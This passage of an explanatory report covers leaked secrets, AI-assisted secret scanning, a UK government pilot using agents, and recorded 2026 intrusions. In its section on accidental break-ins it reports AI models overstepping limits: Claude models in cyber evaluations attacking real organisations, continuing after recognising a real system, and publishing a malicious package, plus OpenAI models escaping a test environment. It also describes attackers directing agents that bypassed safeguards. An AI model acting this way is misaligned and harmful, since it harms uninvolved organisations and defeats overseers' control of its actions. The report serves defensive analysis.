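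These results come from a test set in which half the strings were real secrets, and the small model's alerts were right 99.7% of the time. If it kept the same error rates on the invented set of 10,000 strings with 100 real secrets, it would catch about 98 of the secrets and raise about 26 false alarms. Roughly 79% of its alerts would then be right, compared with 16% of the scanner's.

The small model missed long private keys that did not fit into the text it could take in at once, and it sometimes gave different answers for the same string in different places. A few of its misses were disagreements about what counts as a secret. Rahman and colleagues praise the model for ignoring a login function that accepted the username "user123" and the password "password", because the values lacked the complexity of real credentials. That judgement is questionable, because a password built into a product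 is dangerous however simple it is. A model trained to regard weak passwords as harmless would miss them, which is also one of the scanner's worst mistakes.

Argus tests whether reading more of a project helps identify real secrets. Wang and colleagues assembled 97 cases from real repositories: 57 real secrets and 40 false alarms. When the system judged only the suspicious string, its accuracy was 76%. Reading the nearby text raised this to 77%, and tracing how the rest of the project used the string raised it to 95%, with a precision of 96% and a recall of 95%. GPT-4o without Argus's structure scored between 67% and 75%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. Of another 20 false alarms from well-known projects, Argus dismissed all and GPT-4o dismissed 11.

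Checking all 97 cases cost $2.21 and took 68 minutes. The set is small, so the rise from 77% to 95% amounts to only 17 cases. The recall figure also overstates how many secrets the system finds, because every case came from a TruffleHog scan. Argus uses TruffleHog to pick its candidates, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the later agents cannot recover anything TruffleHog misses. If TruffleHog missed "kayaks2024", no agent would consider it. The system could instead have a language model read the whole repository, but that would cost more.

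### A test on live web pages

A later test used the files that websites send to visitors. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) examined about 2,000 web applications at one organisation, with permission, and found working credentials in the files of 113. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, extracted candidate secrets from those files. A person reviewed them and added others by hand to produce a reference list of 194 secrets. As a check, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately judged Claude's 247 original candidates and agreed on 207.

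Gorijala then ran nine scanners on the same files. Among the scanners that rely on text patterns, TruffleHog did best, finding 71 of the 194 secrets (37%). SecretFinder found 63 but raised 1,402 false alarms, because the compressed scripts on modern websites are full of random-looking labels. SecretSifter, which also uses the names next to a value, found 151 (78%). Gorijala wrote SecretSifter, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

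Claude found 166 of the secrets, or 86%, with 30 false alarms. This isn't a fair score either, because Claude helped to write the answer key. The individual cases are more informative. Claude and SecretSifter recognised all three plain passwords in the answer key, and the other eight scanners recognised none. Claude also identified 32 of 37 blocks of encrypted settings whose key was in the same script, so the encryption gave no real protection. SecretSifter was the only scanner that detected any of these blocks.

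Missing patterns explain part of the gap. Gorijala gave four of the pattern-based scanners six extra rules for the kinds of credential common at this organisation. On a subset of 129 secrets, TruffleHog's recall rose from 7% to 50%. An organisation that knows what its keys look like can therefore improve an ordinary scanner considerably without AI. But 27 of the 194 secrets turned up only in the manual review, because all nine scanners and Claude missed them.

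### The UK government pilot

Security teams need to know what happens when people use a model on their own systems, which benchmarks of how well it labels strings don't measure. The UK government tried this in a 2026 pilot. Its Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran the pilot with specialists from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

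According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, staff from nine government organisations met in person each week for a month and used advanced AI models to search the government's public repositories for serious flaws of any kind, including secrets. The organisers gave the teams access to the models, let them build their own tools, and carried the best ideas forward each week. Public code suited the experiment because the teams could send it to AI companies with little extra review.

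The case study describes three designs:

- **A chain of agents that check one another.** One team passed each repository through six stages, called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each stage read the previous stage's work and challenged it. In one case, an agent lowered the rating of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line, confirmed the exposure again and dealt with the false positives.
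- **Ordinary scanners followed by a model.** Another team ran conventional tools, including Gitleaks, and compiled their results into a ranked list. A model treated the list as leads and read the source code against public catalogues of weaknesses. Further agents examined whether separate findings could combine into a route for an attack, and a last stage confirmed which findings were viable.
- **Reusable instructions.** A third team had audited hundreds of services across its department. It condensed that experience into five skills for Claude, so that anyone in the department could repeat the same checks on any repository.

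The teams reported 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let an outsider bypass a login, read data or run programs on a government machine. One was in the automated workflow of a repository behind an important digital service. An outsider might have used it to reach the secrets available to the workflow and alter the code. Some findings were new, while others were already known to the organisations, which had other protections against them. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

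The centre reports that the models traced weaknesses across the boundaries between services, which it says traditional scanners can't do. Marit's "trial" setting is the same kind of problem on a much smaller scale. The pilot shows that agents with human reviewers can find serious weaknesses in working government code. However, the case study doesn't break the 407 down by type, so we can't tell how many were exposed secrets. It also doesn't report what ordinary scanners would have found in the same repositories, so it doesn't show how much the agents improve on them.

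The models cost £13,000 in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, or about £32 a finding and £1,400 an organisation. These figures exclude the time people spent attending the weekly sessions, building the tools, checking the results and fixing the code, which could easily cost more than the tokens. If a specialist paid £50 an hour had spent two hours on each of the 407 findings, checking alone would have cost £40,700. The average cost per finding also gives equal weight to issues that were already known and critical new ones. It is most useful as a guide to the cost of machine reading, which almost any organisation or attacker can now afford.

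The centre's main lesson is that the design of the system matters more than the choice of model. The strongest results came from giving models narrow tasks in a fixed sequence and having people check anything important. The centre says that with a suitable design, many leading and slightly weaker models are about equally good at searching code. It cites research by the AI Security Institute but publishes no scores for the different models or designs, so readers can't check the claim against the pilot's results. Argus provides some independent support, because its agents used GPT-4o and did far better than GPT-4o alone.

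A model can still be too weak for the job, since BERT and GPT-2 produced very different scores in Biringa and Kul's otherwise similar systems. Well-designed systems also need people. The centre found that agents produce possible findings much faster than staff can check them, and that badly chosen targets waste money and overwhelm the security team. The best findings relied heavily on experts to divide up the problem and supply the wider context. A second phase will add more departments, more models and code that the government does not publish.

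### ControlPlane's findings in government code

In November 2026 the security company ControlPlane published its own search for weaknesses in British public-sector code. Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, reports that Chris Nesbitt-Smith, a researcher at the company, used Anthropic's Claude Opus and Sonnet models to search 349 codebases from 33 public bodies. He found leaked credentials or other weaknesses in two-thirds of them. Lojo (2026), in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*, puts the number of serious flaws at more than 100.

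The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, left a credential for Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, in a public GitHub repository for 18 months. ControlPlane confirmed with a single request that the credential still worked, and found that it gave access to every site the organisation kept on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents.

ControlPlane's results can't be compared directly with the pilot's 407 findings. The government centre doesn't state how many repositories its teams searched, and the two groups may have defined a finding differently or searched some of the same code. Still, ControlPlane's work casts doubt on the centre's description of public government code as having passed extensive scrutiny before publication, since the Planning Inspectorate's credential was still publicly visible. Whether public bodies should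 publish their code at all is disputed, but the guidance in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* already says they should keep secrets out of every repository, public or private.

It is also unclear how much ControlPlane's success depended on AI. Kobie doesn't report whether a model or Nesbitt-Smith spotted the Planning Inspectorate's credential, or whether an ordinary scanner would have flagged it. People write scanner patterns for keys from large companies such as Microsoft. If a scanner could have caught this credential, finding it didn't require AI, and it stayed public for 18 months because nobody ran the scanner or nobody acted on its alert.

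## What recorded intrusions show

The government teams and ControlPlane looked for weaknesses to get them fixed. Attackers ran similar searches in 2026, and investigators have published detailed accounts of several campaigns. AI developers also disclosed that their own models had accidentally broken into real companies during tests.

Most of these intrusions began at an internet-accessible server with a weak password, no login or a software flaw. In the published cases, attackers stole secrets more often than they used them to get in.

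### Weak passwords on exposed firewalls

Administrators set up a firewall through a management page that nobody else should be able to reach. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how an attacker got into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026.

The owners had left the firewalls' management pages open to the whole internet. The attacker's programs found these pages and tried commonly reused passwords on them, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. A correct guess was enough because the firewalls required only a password. A second factor, such as a code from the administrator's phone, would have kept the attacker out, as would a rule that let only a few known addresses reach the pages.

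Each firewall's configuration file also held administrators' passwords, a map of the network, and recoverable passwords for staff who connected from outside. The attacker used these to enter the internal networks. At several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of staff logins and then targeted the backup servers, which criminals often disable before they encrypt a victim's files and demand a ransom. In at least one case, the password for the network's most powerful account was either weak or the same as one on the firewall.

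The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write programs, plan attacks and suggest next steps. Once, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining systems. AWS rates the attacker's own technical skill as low to medium, and believes that one person or a small group did work that used to need a larger and more skilled team. AI probably helped least with breaking in, since attackers have long used simple programs to guess common passwords.

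The attacker's notes from the campaign also record repeated failures. These happened because the target had installed its updates, closed the connections that the attack needed or ran a system that the flaw didn't affect. The notes describe the most important systems at one organisation that the attacker had already entered as "well-protected". When the planned steps failed, the attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

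### Logins that kept an agent out

The person behind the FortiGate campaign directed the work and used AI as an assistant. In a session on 7 May 2026, a different attacker left far more of the decisions to an agent. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, recovered the agent's log and found no instructions from the attacker after the initial task.

The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 Langflow servers on the internet and identified one running a vulnerable version. But the flaw can be exploited only if the owner has turned on automatic login or made one of the server's workflows public, and this owner had done neither. The agent concluded that Langflow was not worth more time.

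The agent then compared ten groups of products and chose n8n, a program that automates office tasks, because many organisations use it and a serious flaw had recently become public. A search listed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. The attack also needed a web form that anyone could fill in without logging in. One of the three servers had forms, but they all required a login. The agent tried more than 50 other servers without finding an open form, and the log ends there.

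The three owners had not installed the update that fixes the flaw, but authentication made up for this on at least one server. That won't always work, because some flaws let a stranger bypass the login.

Unit 42 argues that the attack narrowly failed and would have succeeded against servers with weaker settings. This is plausible, but three vulnerable servers are too few to show how often such an agent would succeed. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. An ordinary program could have checked 40 version numbers just as quickly, so any large time saving probably came from reading about recent flaws and deciding which to pursue.

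The same attacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other servers. The manual attacks used different flaws and targets, so this doesn't show that people are generally better at intrusions than agents.

### Flaws that agents found for themselves

Agents have also succeeded with very little direction. The research group OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from one attacker, documenting break-ins at at least 14 companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker often gave only vague instructions. The agent, usually Claude, examined a company's internet-facing services, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected data and credentials. After each success, it wrote a report estimating what the stolen data was worth.

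The attacker used a copy of Claude stolen from a software developer and had several more stolen copies in their folders. Claude and OpenAI's Codex blocked only ten requests in total, so the AI companies' safeguards gave the victims little protection.

The sessions contain no evidence that the attacker made any money. Help Net Security doesn't report which weakness let the attacker into each company, so the case is better evidence of the skill an attacker needs than of the precautions the victims lacked.

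A larger campaign came to light in October. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. The Reuters journalist Raphael Satter identified the victims from the hacker's records. The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Satter's report appears in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

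The hacker started on 25 September with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October the agents had attacked more than 1,200 online shops and other commercial sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Roughly one attempt in twelve succeeded, typically after about 23 hours of probing. Fagerland estimated that the AI models cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful intrusion. This weakens the assumption that a small or obscure site isn't worth an attacker's time.

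One of these intrusions resembles what could happen to Marit's test server. The agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for other machines connected with the company. They found a control panel open to the internet and a subtle weakness in how it handled data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had made the server run their commands. Claims Journal doesn't say whether the panel had a login. Either way, a firewall that admitted only the company's staff would have stopped the agents from attacking it from outside.

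It's harder to tell how much damage the campaign did. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took. Deere found no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja said the hack affected a separate site that held only product support information. Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site that an outside supplier ran for it. Two smaller businesses confirmed the hacker had got in, but the other victims did not reply. The total of more than 100 therefore rests mainly on the hacker's records, in which the agents reported their own successes.

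Fagerland found criminals using about two dozen installations of the same AI platform the hacker used, and one of these operators had stolen a large collection of credit card details. Claims Journal also mentions a separate series of attacks that the Israeli company Gambit Security documented in September. Those attackers used AI agents to breach 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 card records.

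### Secrets as loot

Moving a key from a web page to the server, as Marit should have done with her email key, hides it from visitors but not from someone who takes over the server. Attackers have stolen keys from servers on a large scale through React2Shell, a flaw in React Server Components, which many developers use to build websites. The flaw lets a stranger run code on a server without logging in. Developers fixed it in 2025, but site owners have to install the update.

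These thefts differ from the leaks in earlier sections because the owners had not published their secrets. The attackers entered through the flaw and copied the settings files where web programs commonly store passwords and keys.

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes one such operation from April 2026. The attacker's system scanned millions of servers and recorded more than 900 successful break-ins. Its archive held settings files with over 30,000 different names, all from a period of less than two weeks. Keys for AI services were the largest category, and the archive also held keys for cloud services, payment companies and databases. The attacker checked which keys were useful and took more data from the most valuable victims, especially in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. Data stolen from a tax advisory firm included bank details, tax records and social security numbers.

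Claude Code helped this attacker understand, repair and improve the scanning system, but the system itself carried out the break-ins. Attackers can also break in without such help. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, found that attackers had used an automated program to steal from 766 servers through React2Shell. The report mentions no AI agent.

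The largest theft took place between 9 and 19 November 2026. *React2Keys*, by the security company CloudSEK, reports that attackers stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims, counting each server as one victim. *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 400, an average of roughly 47 servers and 125 credentials each if 400 is close to the full number. A few large organisations may account for much of the total.

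The attackers used AI services to test the stolen keys, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *React2Keys campaign stole 50,000+ credentials from 19,000 hosts via React2Shell flaw* (2026). They also found new targets through public logs of website certificates, the files that let browsers set up encrypted connections. When a site gets a certificate, the issuer normally records the site's name in one of these logs. The attackers checked six logs every three minutes, according to *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* (Faisal, 2026). They could therefore attack a vulnerable server almost as soon as it went online, before its owner had told anyone about it.

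Installing the update would have prevented both the April and the November thefts. Updating after a theft isn't enough, because the stolen keys work until their owners revoke them. The DFIR Report also recommends moving secrets out of settings files, making them expire quickly and giving each as little access as possible, so that an attacker who gets in finds less to use.

### Break-ins by accident

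AI companies test their models' hacking ability with exercises in simulated networks. The model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. In July 2026, two companies disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during such tests.

OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The models then got into the working systems of Hugging Face, the website for AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that this led Anthropic to review its own tests.

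Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic checked, a Claude model entered real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic believes the safeguards it adds to its public products would have blocked the attacks, but the models ran without them.

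One of the organisations shared its name with the fictional company in an exercise. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company's website and attacked that instead. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

Another model, which Anthropic was using for internal research, also failed to reach its simulated target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. The company had left open a debug page, which shows developers the inner details of a running program, and the model read credentials from it. The model also used SQL injection, an old technique in which an attacker slips database commands into the text that a website accepts from visitors. It stopped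 when it identified the company as real.

This is the clearest published case of an agent breaking in with the help of an exposed secret. The agent found the company while searching thousands of systems for any way in. Nobody had chosen the company as a target, so an organisation can't assume it's safe just because it has no enemies.

In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which Python programmers download code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to reach more of the company's systems. Scanners that run untrusted code should not hold credentials that work on other systems.

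Anthropic says all three incidents involved basic techniques, "such as exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints". An unauthenticated endpoint is an address where a program accepts requests without checking who sent them. This description fits the two direct attacks better than the malicious package. Still, simple precautions would probably have stopped most of the harm, since Claude didn't need to find any complex flaws.

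The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic informed the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had detected anything.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly an operational failure, because Claude had false information about its surroundings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, also attributes them to two faults in the models. The first was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted signs of a real network in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet to solve an exercise. Anthropic calls these findings preliminary.

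The August post also mentions an incident at the AI Security Institute that weakens the first explanation. The institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet for a test, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions, so a mistaken belief that it had no connection can't have caused them. The cause makes little practical difference to the affected organisations, because an agent that misunderstands its task can exploit an open page just as a criminal can.

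### Old weaknesses, found faster

Government agencies hear about attacks that never become public. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reports a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise lack. The difference was that agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run.

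The NCSC said agents can find weaknesses in minutes that "might once have gone unnoticed for years", such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. It said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said the agents' activity was noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future tools may be quieter.

According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the AI attack tool that the NCSC saw most often. The tool was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

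Most of the recorded cases fit the NCSC's description, since guessable passwords, open debug pages and missing updates are all old problems. The control panel in the Reuters case seems to be an exception, because Fagerland was impressed by how the agents exploited it, but it could still be a new example of a familiar kind of weakness. The NCSC's judgement is about kinds of weakness and doesn't imply that agents only repeat published attacks.

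The size of the rise is unclear. Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements may refer to different things, since attackers who guess passwords or find forgotten keys don't need newly discovered flaws. AI-assisted attacks could therefore rise without a matching rise in the exploitation of those flaws.

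The NCSC updated its assessment on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, in which the institute had planted no flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organisations to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours.

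The NCSC's November and December findings are consistent because the first concerned real attacks and the second concerned what the strongest models could do in a test. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the real attacks largely to cheap open models and illegally resold access. Good passwords and promptly installed updates would have stopped most of the attacks so far, but they may do less against an attacker whose model can find new flaws in well-maintained software. Taking an unnecessary server off the internet helps against both kinds of attack.

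### The attackers who left their records open

Nearly all the detailed accounts of deliberate attacks exist because the attackers made the same mistake as Marit and left their files or servers exposed to the internet. Amazon's researchers found the FortiGate attacker's plans and stolen data, unencrypted, on a publicly accessible server. The agent that Unit 42 studied exposed its operator by sharing the operator's entire working folder with the internet. Fagerland found the hackers he described by scanning for installations of their AI platform that they had accidentally left open. The DFIR Report's evidence also came from an exposed server.

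The OALABS attacker ran the agents on somebody else's server, whose owner discovered the intrusion and copied everything. The attacker had also asked Claude to improve a CV that gave the attacker's full name. Cisco Talos's research into how attackers use AI likewise relies on records they left behind by mistake.

Careful attackers are therefore probably under-represented in the published cases, and they may behave differently. The FortiGate attacker gave up on well-defended systems, but a more skilled one might have persisted. These cases could make basic precautions look more effective than they are against the best attackers.

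The same bias limits what these cases can show about leaked secrets. None of them describes an agent that found a working password in a public repository and used it to break in, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. An intruder with a valid key can look like the key's owner, so the victim may never discover the intrusion or may not know where the key came from. Researchers have found working secrets in public code that would give an attacker this kind of access.

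AI companies can find attacks by investigating how people use their models, which doesn't depend on attackers exposing their own servers. Anthropic (2026) describes a political activist with stolen keys, several people seeking money and a state spy, who each attacked multiple victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. However, Anthropic can't see attackers who use other companies' models. The accidental intrusions were found in a review of test records, so that evidence doesn't depend on an attacker's carelessness either. These intrusions also involved exposed credentials, weak passwords and missing authentication.

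The table lists the entry point in each case and the control that was missing, as far as the sources allow.

| Case | Entry point | Missing control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 600 FortiGate firewalls, January and February 2026 | Management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords | Second login factor; limits on who could reach the page | AWS |
| Langflow and n8n servers, May 2026 | None; the agent failed | Updates were missing on some servers, but login requirements and safe settings held | Unit 42 |
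| At least 14 companies | Weaknesses in exposed services; no breakdown by company | Not stated | Help Net Security |
| More than 100 companies' websites, autumn 2026 | Weaknesses in websites; in one case, a control panel open to the internet | For the panel, limits on who could reach it; otherwise not stated | Claims Journal |
| More than 900 React2Shell break-ins, April 2026 | Known software flaw | Software update | The DFIR Report |
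| More than 19,000 servers in the React2Keys thefts, November 2026 | The same flaw | Software update | CloudSEK |
| Company that shared a name with a test target | Weaknesses in its internet-facing systems; details not published | Probably strong passwords or authentication | Anthropic |
| Company that a model found by scanning | Credentials on an open debug page; SQL injection | Restricted debug page; safe handling of visitors' input | Anthropic |
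| Security company that checked new packages | Malware scanner that ran a malicious package | Separation of the scanner from working credentials | Anthropic |

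## What hiding a server or a file is still worth

The victims of those intrusions had not advertised their management pages, debug pages or control panels, but attackers found them anyway. Many similar systems probably went untouched for years because finding and understanding them would have taken a stranger more effort than they were worth. AI agents reduce the effort needed to inspect each one.

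### The cost of looking

tianpan.co's *Security by Obscurity and the Agent Reading Your Wiki*, a blog post, describes obscurity as a time tax on attackers. Hiding a system never made it impossible to attack. It made attackers spend hours on the search, and most targets did not repay those hours.

Suppose p is the chance that a look at one target turns up something usable, V is what the find is worth to the searcher, and c is the cost of looking. Looking pays when

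pV > c

If a small company's forgotten server has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding something worth £5,000 to a criminal, examining it is worth £5 on average. A skilled person whose time costs £50 would lose £45 on average, so nobody would bother. An agent that does the same job for 50p would make £4.50 on average, so the server becomes worth examining even though its security hasn't changed.

Authentication lowers the chance of a usable find (p) rather than raising the cost of looking (c). If a sound login cuts that chance to 1 in 1,000,000, a look is worth half a penny on average, and even an agent that spends only 50p per look loses money. Its cost per look would have to fall by another factor of 100 for it to break even.

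| Searcher and target | Chance of a usable find | Average value of a look | Cost of a look | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, no login | 1 in 1,000 | £5 | £50 | £45 loss |
| Agent, no login | 1 in 1,000 | £5 | 50p | £4.50 gain |
| Agent, sound login | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5p | 50p | 49.5p loss |

These numbers are invented. In the real campaign that Reuters investigated, the AI models cost the hacker roughly $4 per site attacked, or $50 per successful break-in, so they paid for themselves if the average break-in was worth more than $50.

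The formula leaves out the harm to the owner, which can be far greater than V, the value to the attacker. A criminal might pay little for Pellow Boats' bookings, while the company could lose its customers' trust. A spy may want one particular organisation's files and spend almost any amount to find them. A login also lowers p only if it is hard to get past. The FortiGate firewalls all had logins, but the attacker guessed the passwords.

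### Why unlisted servers are often listed

Looking at an unlisted server first requires finding its address, which for many servers takes almost no effort. Setting up a server usually leaves entries in public records that exist for good reasons.

The oldest of these are domain records. Computers reach one another by numerical addresses, and a domain record pairs a readable name with its address. The record has to be public because a visitor's browser must look up the address before it can connect. The registries that manage endings such as .com also provide lists of registered names.

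Certificate logs, which the React2Keys attackers checked every three minutes, contain the name of every site a certificate covers. They exist because browsers trust certificates from many issuers, any of which could make a mistake. With a public log, a domain's owner can notice a certificate that somebody else obtained for that domain. Google's Chrome browser has required logging for new certificates since April 2018. The logs only allow additions, so a test server's name stays there after the server has gone.

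In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) found that "dev" and "test" were among the most common labels at the front of site names in Certificate Transparency logs, each appearing about 250,000 times. Some people had worried from the start that the logs would reveal such names, and the security company Symantec once ran a log designed to conceal that part of the name.

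The same researchers also tested whether anyone was watching the certificate logs. They created 11 site names, each with 12 random characters, and revealed them only by obtaining certificates. The first lookups came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after each name entered a log. Within little more than two hours, strangers' machines had connected to nine of the sites. One machine tried 30 different network ports, probably with malicious intent. The test took place in 2018, well before attackers had AI agents.

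Internet-wide scan indexes record which numerical addresses respond and what kind of service replies. Researchers use them to study the internet, and organisations can use them to check what they have exposed. The older addressing system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a program can try them all in minutes. A stranger can therefore find a server with an IPv4 address even if it has no name, no certificate and no links to it.

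The newer system, IPv6, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses, far too many to try, so scanners rely on domain records, certificates and hitlists, which are lists of addresses that have answered before. In *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, Bin Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of appearing in such records. They took unused blocks of addresses from an internet provider in southern Asia and advertised them in different ways between July 2023 and April 2024. In one block, unwanted traffic rose about tenfold when they added some of its addresses to a hitlist, and about tenfold again when they obtained certificates. The number of networks sending the traffic hardly changed, so mostly the same scanners were sending more traffic to a block that looked busier.

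Published code can also reveal a server. A program that connects to another machine needs that machine's address, so developers write it into the code or a settings file. The note about her test machine in Marit's old settings file is one example. Such addresses may not appear in any index, and a person or agent who reads the file also learns what the machine is for.

### Guessable names and random links

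People choose names like "test" because they are easy to remember, which also makes them easy to guess. Knowing an organisation's habits makes guessing easier still. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a private group on the chat service Discord started using Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it. The group used information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from the AI training company Mercor, to guess where the model was.

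Besides guessing the location, the group used the access of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The case shows that hiding something at a location that follows a pattern gives little protection once examples of the pattern leak, but it doesn't show that an outsider with no access could have got in with a correct guess alone.

A long random link is much harder to guess. Many services give each shared document an address that contains a random string, and a common format has 122 random bits, each either 0 or 1. The number of possible strings is

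2¹²² ≈ 5.3 × 10³⁶

If a service had issued a billion of these links and a stranger tried a billion guesses a second, finding one that works would take about 170 billion years on average. Most services couldn't even answer guesses that fast. An AI agent can't shorten the search by reasoning, because a properly random string has no pattern to work out.

An unlisted link stops protecting a document once the link appears somewhere others can read it, because the service lets anyone with the link open the document without checking who they are. Browsers save the link in their history, servers may log it, and colleagues paste it into messages.

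Links to shared Claude conversations failed in this way in July 2026. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports that at least 200 of the conversations appeared in search results. Some contained CVs with names and contact details, and others dealt with healthcare. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not given search engines a list of the chats, which suggests that users had posted the links in public.

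Users could still have been surprised even if both parts of the spokeswoman's statement were true, because the sharing page said that "anyone with the link" could view a chat but didn't warn that a search engine might find the link. Anthropic later blocked search engines from listing the chats, but people had already saved and circulated many of them. A login requirement would have kept search engines and strangers out of the chats even after the links spread.

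### Anthropic's two exposures in March 2026

Anthropic had already exposed its own unannounced material twice that spring. In March, the content management system that stores and publishes articles and images for its website held close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on the company's news or research pages. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that anyone with the technical knowledge to request the files could read them without logging in.

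The system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and Anthropic's staff had apparently forgotten to mark some of them. Many of the files were discarded images and logos. They also included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, then unknown to the public, and plans for a private retreat for European chief executives. Fortune told Anthropic on 26 March, and the company closed off access the same day.

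Accounts differ on who found the files. Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) says that Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge separately found and reviewed the documents. Quartz, a business news site, says that Nolan identified the exposed data and that the two researchers assessed it at Fortune's request.

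None of these accounts mentions AI in the discovery. Anthropic said the cause was human error and had nothing to do with its AI tools, but that is a separate question from how somebody found the files. *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a personal blog post on iter.ca, points out that the details were never published. Its author used Claude only afterwards, to check a theory about what had gone wrong.

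That check also showed that strangers could still read the draft after Anthropic had removed it, because the system kept old versions of its documents, much as Git does. The author emailed Anthropic that night, and by the next morning the company had shut off all access without a login. The author also found that Anthropic had last edited the draft on 13 March, so it may have been readable for 13 days before Fortune's report, and others could have read it without telling anyone.

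The second exposure came on 31 March, when Anthropic published a routine update to Claude Code on a public registry where developers download software. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the update accidentally included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the program's full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou quickly discovered the file, and within hours other people had copied the code across GitHub. Axios doesn't mention any use of AI in the discovery.

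Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) that the leak contained about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic said the leaked files included no customer data or credentials and blamed human error in packaging the release. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. Anthropic had never announced the archive's address, but the published update contained a link to it. If the storage had required a login, strangers could not have used that link to get the code.

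Nolan argues that AI coding tools make exposed files like the 3,000 much easier to find. That is plausible, but neither exposure is evidence for it, since people may have found both without such tools. In terms of the cost argument, V is high for Anthropic because many people want to know what it is working on, so hours of human searching were already worthwhile. Cheap agents make much more difference to a company like Pellow Boats, which no skilled person would have spent an afternoon investigating.

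### Had ordinary scanners already ended obscurity?

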